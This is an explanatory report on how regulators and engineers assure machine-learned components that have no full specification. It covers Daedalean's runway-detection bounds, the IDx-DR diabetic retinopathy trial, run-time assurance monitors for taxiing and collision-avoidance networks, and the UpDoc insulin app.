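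ε ≈ 5.8σ / √n

With σ no greater than 5 and n at one million test images, ε is about 0.03. For the horizontal position of the point where the runway's edges would meet, the average error on the available images was 0.28, so the average in service should be between about 0.26 and 0.31. The chance that at least one of the bounds calculated this way is wrong is about one in ten million.

The million images did not exist. The calculation assumed that a test set of that size would give the same results as the much smaller validation sets. Collecting that many images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. With 10,000 images, closer to what the team had, the margin would be ten times as wide and about as large as the error itself. The team also removed one runway from the calculation because the network's errors on it were biased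 and would have distorted the later analysis. Because the bound leaves out a runway on which the network did badly, it cannot support a claim about runways in general.

The images are not independent either. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors persisted for about three seconds, or 18 frames. A million consecutive frames would then carry about as much information as 55,000 independent ones, which makes the margin about four times as wide. Correlated errors also affect their estimate of how often the system loses a runway. If the first network misses the runway in 10% of frames, and the system loses it only after ten misses in a row, they put the chance of this happening within five minutes at about 1.6 in ten million. This estimate assumes that misses are independent, but ten frames last only 1.7 seconds, and whatever causes one miss may last through all ten. They made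 the assumption for simplicity and say a complete assessment would have to allow for correlation.

Finally, the bound limits the average and spread of the errors, but a rare large error is more likely to cause an accident. The team simulated how errors of this size would pass through the rest of the system on two example approaches, running each 20 times. The smoothing filter removed the large outliers, but the team again treated errors as independent from frame to frame.

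### Detecting images outside the domain

None of these estimates applies to an image from outside the domain, so the system needs a way to detect such images and withhold guidance. Some checks use ordinary software. Satellite navigation can show whether the aircraft is within the distance and angle limits, and a short program can measure the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness.

A further check compares the outputs of the four copies of the second network. The copies have the same design but started training from different random weights, so their outputs should differ most on images unlike those they were trained on. The software combines this difference with the uncertainty that each copy outputs, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be low enough to catch bad images without rejecting too many good ones.

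The team tested this check on images in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway. At the chosen threshold, the team reports a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. Recall rises with the threshold in its results, so these figures appear to mean that the check accepted 96.4% of the genuine runways and that 1.4% of the images it accepted were mistakes. The precision depends on how many mistakes the team put in the test, so it does not predict how often the check would accept a mistake in flight. The genuine runways it rejected were very close, very distant or hard to see.

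This test set contained objects that were not runways. It is harder to detect a real runway that differs from the training images in an important way, and for such runways the check depends on the networks' own uncertainty estimates. Across all the validation images, the four networks' combined estimates were usually too high, which is the safer error. But on the unseen runways in the earlier comparison, they were much too low. The check may therefore be least reliable on unseen runways, where the pilot needs it most.

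### What a list of parameters leaves out

Two photographs can match on every parameter in the domain and still look very different. Suppose both show an asphalt runway 30 metres wide, from one nautical mile away on a 3° approach, under an overcast October sky. In one, the runway is dry, while in the other it is wet and reflects the clouds, and a row of construction vehicles stands beside it. Both images fall in the same box, and either one is enough to mark the box as covered, so the coverage figures would not show whether the network fails on wet runways.

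Someone could add surface water to the list of parameters, but only after thinking of it. The list is itself a specification, and it can be incomplete for the same reason as the requirements it replaced. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a related weakness in EASA's framework, which gives developers only limited guidance on defining the whole system's domain, deriving the network's domain from it, and tracing one to the other.

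Balduzzi and colleagues recognise that explicit parameters may miss things that are hard to describe. One of their answers is to learn a description of the domain from images. Developers can collect many more images for this than for training, because nobody has to label them. A program looks for the main ways the images vary, and developers check that the training data include all of them. This could reveal that wet runways form a distinct group that nobody had listed. However, people may find the groups hard to interpret, and the program can find only the variation that the collected images contain.

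Another answer is to examine which parts of an image the network uses. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred the runway in some images and everything except the runway in others. Blurring the runway generally caused much larger errors, which suggests that the network relies mainly on the runway and would tolerate many changes in the background. This is useful evidence against failures such as the network having learned to recognise a particular hangar. But it does not show how the network will respond to a change in the runway, and they accept that such methods cannot guarantee that the network will generalise.

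The remaining answer is to limit the harm an unlisted condition can do by keeping a pilot in charge or adding an independent monitor. Balduzzi and colleagues consider an independent cross-check essential for the fully autonomous version. Limiting the harm is the strongest of the three answers because nobody has to foresee the condition, but it means no longer trying to show that the network is right everywhere in its domain.

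### Europe's guidance and proposed rules

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which includes Daedalean's landing aid as one of its worked examples. EASA asks developers to describe the application and its domain, assess its safety, security and ethical effects, and follow a learning assurance process. It also asks them to explain the system's behaviour to the people who need to understand it, design the human role, and reduce any remaining risk. The amount of work depends on the risk. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular certification project.

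EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI cooperates with a person and may act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Issue 2 covers machine learning, including deep neural networks, at the first two levels. EASA leaves logic-based AI and combinations of different methods, which it says include generative AI based on large language models, to later issues. Balduzzi and colleagues put the advisory version of the landing aid at Level 1 and the autonomous version at Levels 2 to 3, so Issue 2 may not cover the version that most needs guidance.

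The binding rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends the specifications to apply first in the areas of aviation that the Act names, and to provide a framework that it could later extend to others. EASA's September 2026 account of its work lists no other rule proposal. The account also lists a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, from June 2026, and includes reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), large language models and logic-based AI as topics for discussion at a conference that month.

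Developers will also need an industry standard that explains in detail how to satisfy such rules, as DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE has been working on one since 2019, under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the committee to publish its process standard by the end of 2022. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of the gaps for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

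### The American approach

The FAA sponsored the landing study partly to find out whether learning assurance could satisfy the intent of its certification process. It chose small private aircraft as a low-risk first use. It also wanted to learn what to require of AI in optional equipment that may improve safety. The study does not represent FAA policy.

The agency has also sponsored research into using the Overarching Properties for learned software. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply the properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown, using cameras on the nose and both wings. They assume that the system needs Level A, because their previous example had only minor consequences if it failed. For each of the three properties, they build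 an argument linking evidence about the network's data, accuracy and robustness to the hazards of the whole aircraft. They also write requirements for the risk that the network behaves unpredictably, including one for the flight management system that uses the network's output.

EASA's approach gives developers a common list of objectives, which makes applications easier to compare. The American approach would let applicants choose their evidence but require them to explain explicitly why it is enough. This suits unusual systems, though it leaves more to the evaluator's judgement. It also does not remove the problem of the missing parameter, because the Correctness property applies to all foreseeable operating conditions and someone still has to foresee them. Paul and colleagues consider their results promising but say the method needs more work before it is robust and practical.

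### No certified landing network yet

The landing aid in the FAA study was a prototype whose hardware and software were not meant to satisfy the aviation standards. The team described its work as an overview of a certification exercise, not a complete one.

A related product, PilotEye, went further. It warns pilots of other aircraft, and combines Daedalean's networks with equipment from the American manufacturer Avidyne. Avidyne told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had previously analysed engine data but had not performed a critical task like this in real time. The company applied for FAA approval at Level C in December 2021. While the application was pending, Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* predicted that PilotEye would become the first certified cockpit application in civil aviation with a machine-learned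 component. In September 2026, EASA still described AI that assists aircrew as something the industry was exploring, and named no certified example.

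## IDx-DR: accepting a diagnostic AI by clinical trial

In April 2018, more than a year before Daedalean and EASA began their first project, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a medical device built largely on neural networks. It checks images of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage caused by diabetes. It gives its result in a primary care office, and no clinician has to read the images. Nobody can write out its rule for telling a diseased eye from a healthy one, but its task was narrow enough to test in one clinical trial.

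### The task and the rule

More than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight to diabetic retinopathy each year, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) give these figures in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* as the reason for moving the examination into primary care. Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that makes the device and paid for the trial.

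A staff member at the practice photographs each eye twice, and the software checks whether the four images are good enough. If they are, a set of detectors looks for the tiny bulges in blood vessels, the bleeds and the fatty deposits that mark the disease. Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million image patches. Another learned algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one answer. People chose which signs the software looks for, but training determined how much of each sign, and in which combination, counts as disease.

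The software gives one of two answers: the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). The intended use covers adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and only images from the Topcon NW400 camera.

The threshold between mild and more than mild disease comes from a severity scale that eye researchers already used. A patient has more than mild disease at level 35 or higher, or with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. American ophthalmologists recommend yearly checks for patients below the threshold and an evaluation for treatment for those above it. The profession had therefore defined the correct answer independently of the software.

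The trial did not need the missing specification because it compared the device's answer for each patient with the diagnosis that experts reached from better evidence.

### The reference standard

From January to July 2017, ten primary care practices across the United States enrolled 900 adults. The device's operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer dilated the patient's pupils and used a different camera to take a second set of pictures, which were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina.

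Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the second set of pictures without knowing the device's results, and a majority decided each grade. An outside company held the locked software and the results, so IDx could not change the software or see the results until the trial was over.

The better pictures made the test harder. In a laboratory study, an almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97%, meaning that it found 97% of the patients with the disease. The experts in that study graded the same images as the software, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the trial, sensitivity was 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the experts' wider stereoscopic pictures, and partly to novice photographers and less selected patients.

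Even this reference standard was imperfect. The OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients, but the readers had recognised it from the photographs in only six. The device flagged 16 of the 19. Because the main analysis relied on photographs alone, a few of the device's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

### From counts to a pass

Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a grade from the reading centre and an answer from the device.

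| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device detected disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Device did not detect disease | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 173 out of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the device cleared, was 556 out of 621, or 89.5%. The protocol set a floor for each measure. To pass, the device needed a lower confidence bound above the floor on both, so that chance would be an unlikely explanation for the result.

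| Measure | Result | Lower 97.5% bound | Floor | Value assumed in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 81.1% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 86.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The lower bound can be roughly estimated from the standard error of the sensitivity, which is √(0.874 × 0.126 / 198), or about 2.4 percentage points. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from 87.4% gives 82.7%, slightly above the published bound. By a simple binomial test, the device would have passed with about 161 correct detections out of 198, so it could have missed about 37 diseased patients instead of 25.

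The published accounts are unclear about this rule. Abràmoff and colleagues write in their abstract that the device exceeded endpoints of 85% and 82.5%, and the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, calls those figures the performance thresholds. In the paper's statistical section, though, they are the values the team expected when it calculated how many patients to enrol. The measured sensitivity was above 85%, but the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%, which would have taken about 179 detections.

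Too few of the first participants had the disease, so partway through the trial the practices began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar. About 32% of these recruits had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the others. After a statistical correction for this difference, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

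Recruiting sicker patients also raises the share of positive results that are correct, which was 73% in the trial. If the same device tested 1,000 patients in a practice where 10% have the disease, it would refer 87 of the 100 patients with the disease and about 94 of the 900 without it, so fewer than half of its referrals would be correct.

### Patients without a grade

A device can improve its apparent accuracy by giving no result for hard cases. In the trial, 33 patients received only a message that their images were too poor, although the reading centre graded them. Ten of the 33 had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173 out of 208, or 83%, which would still have passed. Counting them as found raises it to 88%, but that is fair only where practices follow the instructions to send such patients to a specialist.

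Another 40 patients had no complete grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues tested the worst case by assuming the device was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, less than two percentage points above the floor. The FDA's summary gives slightly different counts (38 patients with poor images and 35 without a grade) but the same worst-case result.

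About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, while almost a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils. In a separate check, three operators using two cameras performed the procedure ten times on each of 24 patients. The system's result was the same every time for 23 patients and changed once for the other.

The trial found no significant effect of race, sex or practice on accuracy. But it included only 198 diseased patients, so it could have missed a sizeable difference between groups. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian.

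### Who chose the goals

Abràmoff's team designed the trial with FDA advice on its endpoints and statistics. The team says it based the goals on "anticipated enrollment numbers" and regulatory requirements, so what counted as good enough depended partly on how many patients IDx could recruit.

Although the FDA considered missed disease the main risk, the trial set a lower floor for sensitivity than for specificity, probably because patients with the disease are scarce. Showing that sensitivity exceeds 75%, when the team expected 85%, required 149 of them. A floor of 80% would have required about 530, and therefore more than 2,000 participants.

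Abràmoff and colleagues also cite three studies in which ophthalmologists doing ordinary eye examinations found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the same grading scale identifies. The 75% floor is just above the best of these results. Many of the device's patients would otherwise have had no examination.

The software's referral threshold also involves a trade-off. Suppose a more sensitive threshold would find ten of the missed patients but refer 60 more healthy ones. The change is worth making only if a missed case is more than six times as bad as a needless referral. The designers of ACAS X had to write such ratios down as penalties, whereas in IDx-DR the ratio is implicit in the threshold that the company fixed before the trial.

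The FDA judged a needless referral to be nearly harmless, since people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. It accepted the missed cases because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings give further chances to find it. The repeatability check suggests that the device will tend to give the same wrong answer for an unchanged eye, so two misses in a row would probably happen to more than the 1.6% of diseased patients expected if misses were independent. Later screenings therefore protect patients mostly because the disease becomes easier to detect as it worsens. There is good evidence that the device detects worse disease. It found every patient at level 43 or above, and 24 of the 25 it missed had only level 35 disease, the mildest that counts.

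### Special controls for later devices

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through De Novo classification and turned the main features of this case into special controls for the new device type, retinal diagnostic software. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, contains the text as codified in January 2022. Manufacturers must:

- measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results for each condition the software reports, with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use;
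- measure how much the output varies with the operator and the camera;
- justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent, the assumption that failed for consecutive frames of Daedalean's runway video;
- provide a training programme and test its effect on users;
- write a protocol defining how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
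- warn users not to screen for any other disease.

The controls set no pass mark and do not mention a reference standard, although the rule for devices that detect misaligned eyes, a few entries later, requires a "clearly defined reference standard". Each manufacturer still has to agree on both with the FDA.

The goals have become stricter since. AEYE-DS, a competitor that the FDA cleared in November 2022, had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, which applied to the lower confidence bound, as with IDx-DR, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. IDx-DR's lower bound for sensitivity, 81.1%, would have narrowly missed the sensitivity goal. AEYE-DS passed in a study of 531 people, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%. EyeArt, cleared in 2020, had a trial with 655 participants, and Innolitics lists sensitivities of 93% to 100% across its patient groups.

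Updates to IDx-DR needed less evidence. For one in 2021, Innolitics records that the company submitted no new clinical data, only software tests and a check that untrained people could use the new screens. For the next update, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that the company ran the new software on the images from the original trial and obtained almost the same accuracy, 87.7% and 90.1%. Reusing the images saves work because experts have already graded them, but it becomes less convincing each time, since developers can come to favour changes that suit those particular patients.

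A version with a new handheld camera, which takes a single, lower-contrast image of each eye, needed its own trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that trial, which took place at eight practices in 2023.

### Routine use

The least favourable recent results come from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the device on 875 inpatients there in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of the patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. It graded images from 63% of the patients, compared with 96% in the American trial.

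The hospital's procedure explains much of the difference. Staff used no drops and could not retake a picture once the software had rejected it. The device could grade 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm. Practice also mattered. One medical student's rejection rate fell from 47% of patients on the first day to none on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

The European version of the device grades disease on a four-step scale. When it gave a grade, it agreed with an ophthalmologist's examination in 54% of patients, rated the disease as more severe in 41%, and rated it as less severe in 5%. A single ophthalmologist is a weaker reference standard than three readers with stereoscopic pictures, so some of the higher grades could have been right. But ophthalmologists who graded the device's images also gave lower grades than the device in 44% of cases, which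 suggests that many of the higher grades were too high. The device's sensitivity for severe disease was high, at 94%.

The study included children, patients already treated for retinopathy, and some images from a second camera. All of these fall outside the use the FDA authorised, so the results do not contradict the trial, but they do show how much its result depended on the stated population and procedure.

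Galindez, Wang and colleagues judged the device, now called LumineticsCore, reliable in 225 mostly African American patients in New Orleans, in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. However, 30% of those with a positive result missed their specialist appointment, and a correct referral can't protect a patient's sight if the patient doesn't attend. Screening on the spot may improve attendance. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. All of those offered an autonomous AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral. After an abnormal result, 64% went on to see an eye specialist, compared with 22% in the control group.

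Studies of other products raise the question of how many false alarms are acceptable. In Oslo, EyeArt detected 89.7% of patients who needed referral and correctly cleared 83.0% of the rest, according to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025). The British Diabetic Association asks for at least 80% on the first measure and 95% on the second, so EyeArt met only the first requirement. IDx-DR's trial result would also have met only the first. A Danish study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), also found many false positives and identified no universally accepted threshold for such systems.

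The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle database lists one adverse-event report for this type of device, from 2025, concerning glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. Having only one report is weak evidence of safety, because if the device wrongly clears a patient who later loses sight, people may never connect the loss with the screening.

### What other AI devices bring

Few AI-enabled devices go through a trial like IDx-DR's before reaching the market. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of all 903 such devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024.

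| Evidence in the public record | Devices | Share of 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study, randomised | 12 | 1.3% |
| Clinical study, prospective but not randomised | 41 | 4.5% |
| Clinical study, retrospective | 193 | 21.4% |
| Clinical study, design not stated | 259 | 28.7% |
| Explicitly no clinical study | 218 | 24.1% |
| Not stated | 180 | 19.9% |

Only 183 records included a sensitivity figure. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study, 29% had results by sex and 23% by age. Almost all of the 903 devices had gone through the 510(k) route, so the count may overstate the problem a little. The 2021 update of IDx-DR, for example, has no clinical study of its own but relies on a good earlier one.

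The FDA had recorded recalls for 43 of the devices. Of these, 30% had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the devices that were not recalled. But two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The lower rate of clinical studies among recalled devices therefore does not establish that such studies prevent recalls.

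*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had measured results such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The researchers found registrations through links in FDA summaries, so they probably missed some. IDx-DR's trial would not have counted among the three, because it measured agreement with a diagnosis. That is a reasonable substitute for retinopathy, since doctors already have good evidence that early detection saves sight. Accuracy is much weaker evidence of benefit when a device predicts something doctors do not yet know how to act on.

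### How far one trial can reach

Acceptance by clinical trial requires that people can establish the correct diagnosis without the device, using better information than the device has. The task must also be narrow enough for one sample of patients to represent. A relatively high permitted error rate also makes the trial easier. A few hundred patients are enough to show that a device finds more than three-quarters of cases, but far too few to show that it fails as rarely as aviation standards require.

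A slightly broader intended use would have required a much larger trial. Eleven of the 819 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the device gave six of them a negative result. Those results were not errors, because glaucoma is outside the device's intended use and the label warns that the device does not screen for it. If IDx had wanted to add that sign with the same statistical goals, it would have needed 149 patients who had it. At the rate seen in the trial, the practices would have had to enrol about 11,000 people to find them. Each further condition would need its own cases, its own reference standard and its own decision about how many misses to accept.

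## Putting a specified component around an unspecified one

When experts cannot supply the right answers the way they did for IDx-DR, or when a trial would have to be impossibly large, developers can limit the harm the unspecified component can do by surrounding it with simpler, fully specified components. They then base most of the safety argument on those simpler components. In aviation, this design is called run-time assurance. A simple monitor checks a complex component during use, and a fallback takes over when the aircraft reaches a limit.

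### How run-time assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run-time assurance, with the pilot as the component that nobody can fully verify. The system needed a prediction of whether the aircraft was about to hit the ground and a manoeuvre that would prevent it, but not a description of good flying. NASA has credited the collision-avoidance system with saving nine lives. In June 2025 the defence company Shield AI (2025) flew a ground-collision system with several monitors on a Cessna 170, as a step towards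 supervising its own autonomous flight software.

The standards body ASTM International published a standard for such designs in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It is meant for drones, though parts of it may suit piloted aircraft. In the standard, a "complex function" is anything that has not gone through aviation's usual assurance process, such as a neural network or a computer built for cars. Developers must specify and test the four other components that surround the complex function.

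| Component | What it does | What developers have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other three components use them | Valid ranges, and which measurements should agree |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both | The limits, the reaction time and an acceptable rate of false alarms |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe after the monitor intervenes | The situations in which it works |
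| Switch | Passes on commands from either the complex function or a recovery function | How to keep exactly one source in control, without a dangerous jolt at the change |

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the surrounding components need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a wrong command could cause a catastrophe, the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need Level A. This is feasible because engineers can write requirements for all three and trace them to code, without having to trace a network's weights to requirements or state the right output for every image. Developers should also be able to upgrade the network after approval with little recertification.

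Testers still need to know roughly how often the network misbehaves. If it gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is allowed at most one accident from this cause in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback can be allowed to fail in at most one in a million interventions. By the rule of three, three million simulated interventions without a failure would show this with 95% confidence, provided they resemble the ones the network will cause. If the network gives a dangerous command every hour, the monitor and fallback can be allowed to fail in only one in a billion interventions, and testing them becomes about as hard as testing the whole system. ASTM accordingly advises developers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

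### Setting the limits

ASTM distinguishes the bounds an aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor intervenes. The threshold has to leave room for measurement error, delay and the recovery.

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of a runway's centreline. It is taxiing at 10 metres per second and drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. The monitor's estimate of its position may be wrong by 1 metre. The monitor takes half a second to react, during which the aircraft drifts 0.5 metres. Braking takes four seconds, and the aircraft drifts 2 metres more as it slows. The monitor must therefore intervene 6.5 metres from the centreline. If the aircraft points in the same direction but goes twice as fast, it drifts 1 metre during the delay and 8 metres while braking. With the 1-metre measurement error, this uses up all 10 metres, so the monitor would have to stop even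 an aircraft on the centreline.

An aircraft can therefore be within its bounds when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. They also warn that a large difference between the real system and the engineers' model invalidates any guarantee derived from the model. If braking from 10 metres per second took eight seconds on a wet runway instead of four, the aircraft would drift 4 metres as it slowed, and a monitor set to 6.5 metres would intervene too late.

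Developers also have to work out where the protection applies. ASTM defines its coverage as:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Here each M is the set of situations in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and each R is the set in which one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the situations that both sides share. A situation is not covered if a monitor can detect the problem but no recovery function can solve it. Nagarajan and colleagues say developers can deal with a gap by building another monitor or recovery function, or by prohibiting use of the complex function in that situation.

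This gives testers something definite to show, which is that a monitor and a suitable fallback work everywhere the network may operate. The network's own errors matter mainly through how often they trigger an intervention.

### A taxiing network trained in the wrong light

The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace and three research partners tried this design on an experimental Boeing taxiing system, with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020), who worked on the project at Collins, describes a neural network that estimates the centreline's position from camera images to guide the steering. The team wanted to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it more often than necessary.

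Three monitors estimated the distance from the centreline by conventional methods:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's movements from its measured velocity.
- The vision monitor looked for the edges and pattern of the painted line.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations when neither of the others was available.

Software selected the estimate with the highest confidence and predicted where the aircraft would stop if it braked. It then commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so it can avoid a full stop. The team generated this software from formal specifications, together with a proof that it met those specifications. A fourth monitor checked whether the current images resembled the network's training data, which helped determine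 when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing.

To make the network fail, the team trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace has published videos of the system with and without the monitors. These demonstrations show that the mechanism can catch a badly trained network, but there are too few of them to establish how often it would miss one.

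Poor training was also an easy test of the monitors, because the time of day has little effect on GPS. A fault that affected several monitors would be harder. The vision monitor's estimate can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates. If the vision monitor mistook another painted line for the centreline, its error could spread to the other two monitors.

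Cofer accepts that the network may still behave unexpectedly and argues that the design prevents this from affecting safety. Under the Overarching Properties, this is an argument for Innocuity. It does not establish Intent, because an aircraft that stops whenever its network fails would meet its safety requirement even if the network failed every afternoon. Making the network useful takes separate work. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did some of this work in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They used a flight simulator to search automatically for conditions in which a Boeing taxiing network failed, and also applied their tools to retraining it.

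### A collision-avoidance network with a backup planner

The project's next example was a Boeing network that steers an aircraft around another at the same altitude. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary trained it by trial and error in about a million simulated encounters (*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, 2023). The network scored 100 points for avoiding the other aircraft and returning to its route, lost 10 for avoiding it but missing the route, and lost 100 for coming closer than the required 1,000 metres.

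In more than 10,000 random test encounters, the network succeeded 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider a 2% failure rate too high for the network to work alone and say it needs a safety layer.

Cofer (2023) describes such a layer in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. When another aircraft poses a threat, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and checks whether each proposed route would keep them far enough apart. A selector then chooses one of the two routes. The monitor can check a route before the aircraft flies it because the network produces a list of points to fly through rather than controlling the rudder and throttle directly.

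Boeing demonstrated the network on a Cessna 208 in Washington State in 2021, and Cofer's team published a paper on flight tests with run-time assurance the following year. The demonstrations Cofer describes included encounters from various directions, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. In some, the system had to replan to extend the period it had checked. Cofer doesn't report the number of encounters or how close the aircraft came, so his account can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

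The team also used a solver to check the network itself. They confirmed that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. With a monitor in place, engineers could leave this fault in the network if the backup planner reliably offered a safe route in the same situation.

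A backup planner can't help when no safe route exists. Osipychev and colleagues found that most of the network's failures began with the aircraft so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. To prevent those conflicts, the system would have to raise the alarm earlier, while a backup could still work.

The monitor's prediction also depends on assumptions about the other aircraft. In Boeing's simulations, the other aircraft never reacted or changed its plans, and the network knew both aircraft's positions perfectly. A monitor that relied on the same assumptions could approve a route that became dangerous when the other pilot turned. Trials outside simulation are therefore valuable, but *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that real-world validation was still limited.

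### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed calculation

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. It separates the dose calculation, which a clinician can specify, from the conversation, which nobody can specify in full. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken, either in a form or to a conversational agent by voice or chat. Software then computes the next dose from the clinician's plan.

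UpDoc, which makes the app, describes the agent as a language model. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product lists the agent as a "Conversation Service", alongside a "Clinical Service", and does not mention a language model.

This arrangement is stricter than the one in aviation. The taxiing network steers until a monitor intervenes, but UpDoc's agent is never allowed to choose a dose. By default, the calculation can change a dose by no more than 20% at a time, though the clinician can set a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

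The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December, less than three months after receiving the application. It found the product substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system in which patients enter data on a keypad. The company listed voice and chat entry among the key differences, but both products have the same intended use.

The FDA wrote "Not applicable" in the sections of its decision summary for clinical studies and for non-clinical performance, which would cover bench tests. It relied instead on software documentation and human-factors studies. The documentation traced the intended use to the software's functions, analysed the risks and covered tests across the expected situations. Because a wrong dose could seriously harm a patient, the documentation had to meet the requirements for software of "major" concern. In the human-factors studies, clinicians and patients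 with varying experience of technology carried out the critical tasks, and the FDA concluded that they could do so safely. The summary does not give the number of participants or how often the agent recorded something incorrectly.

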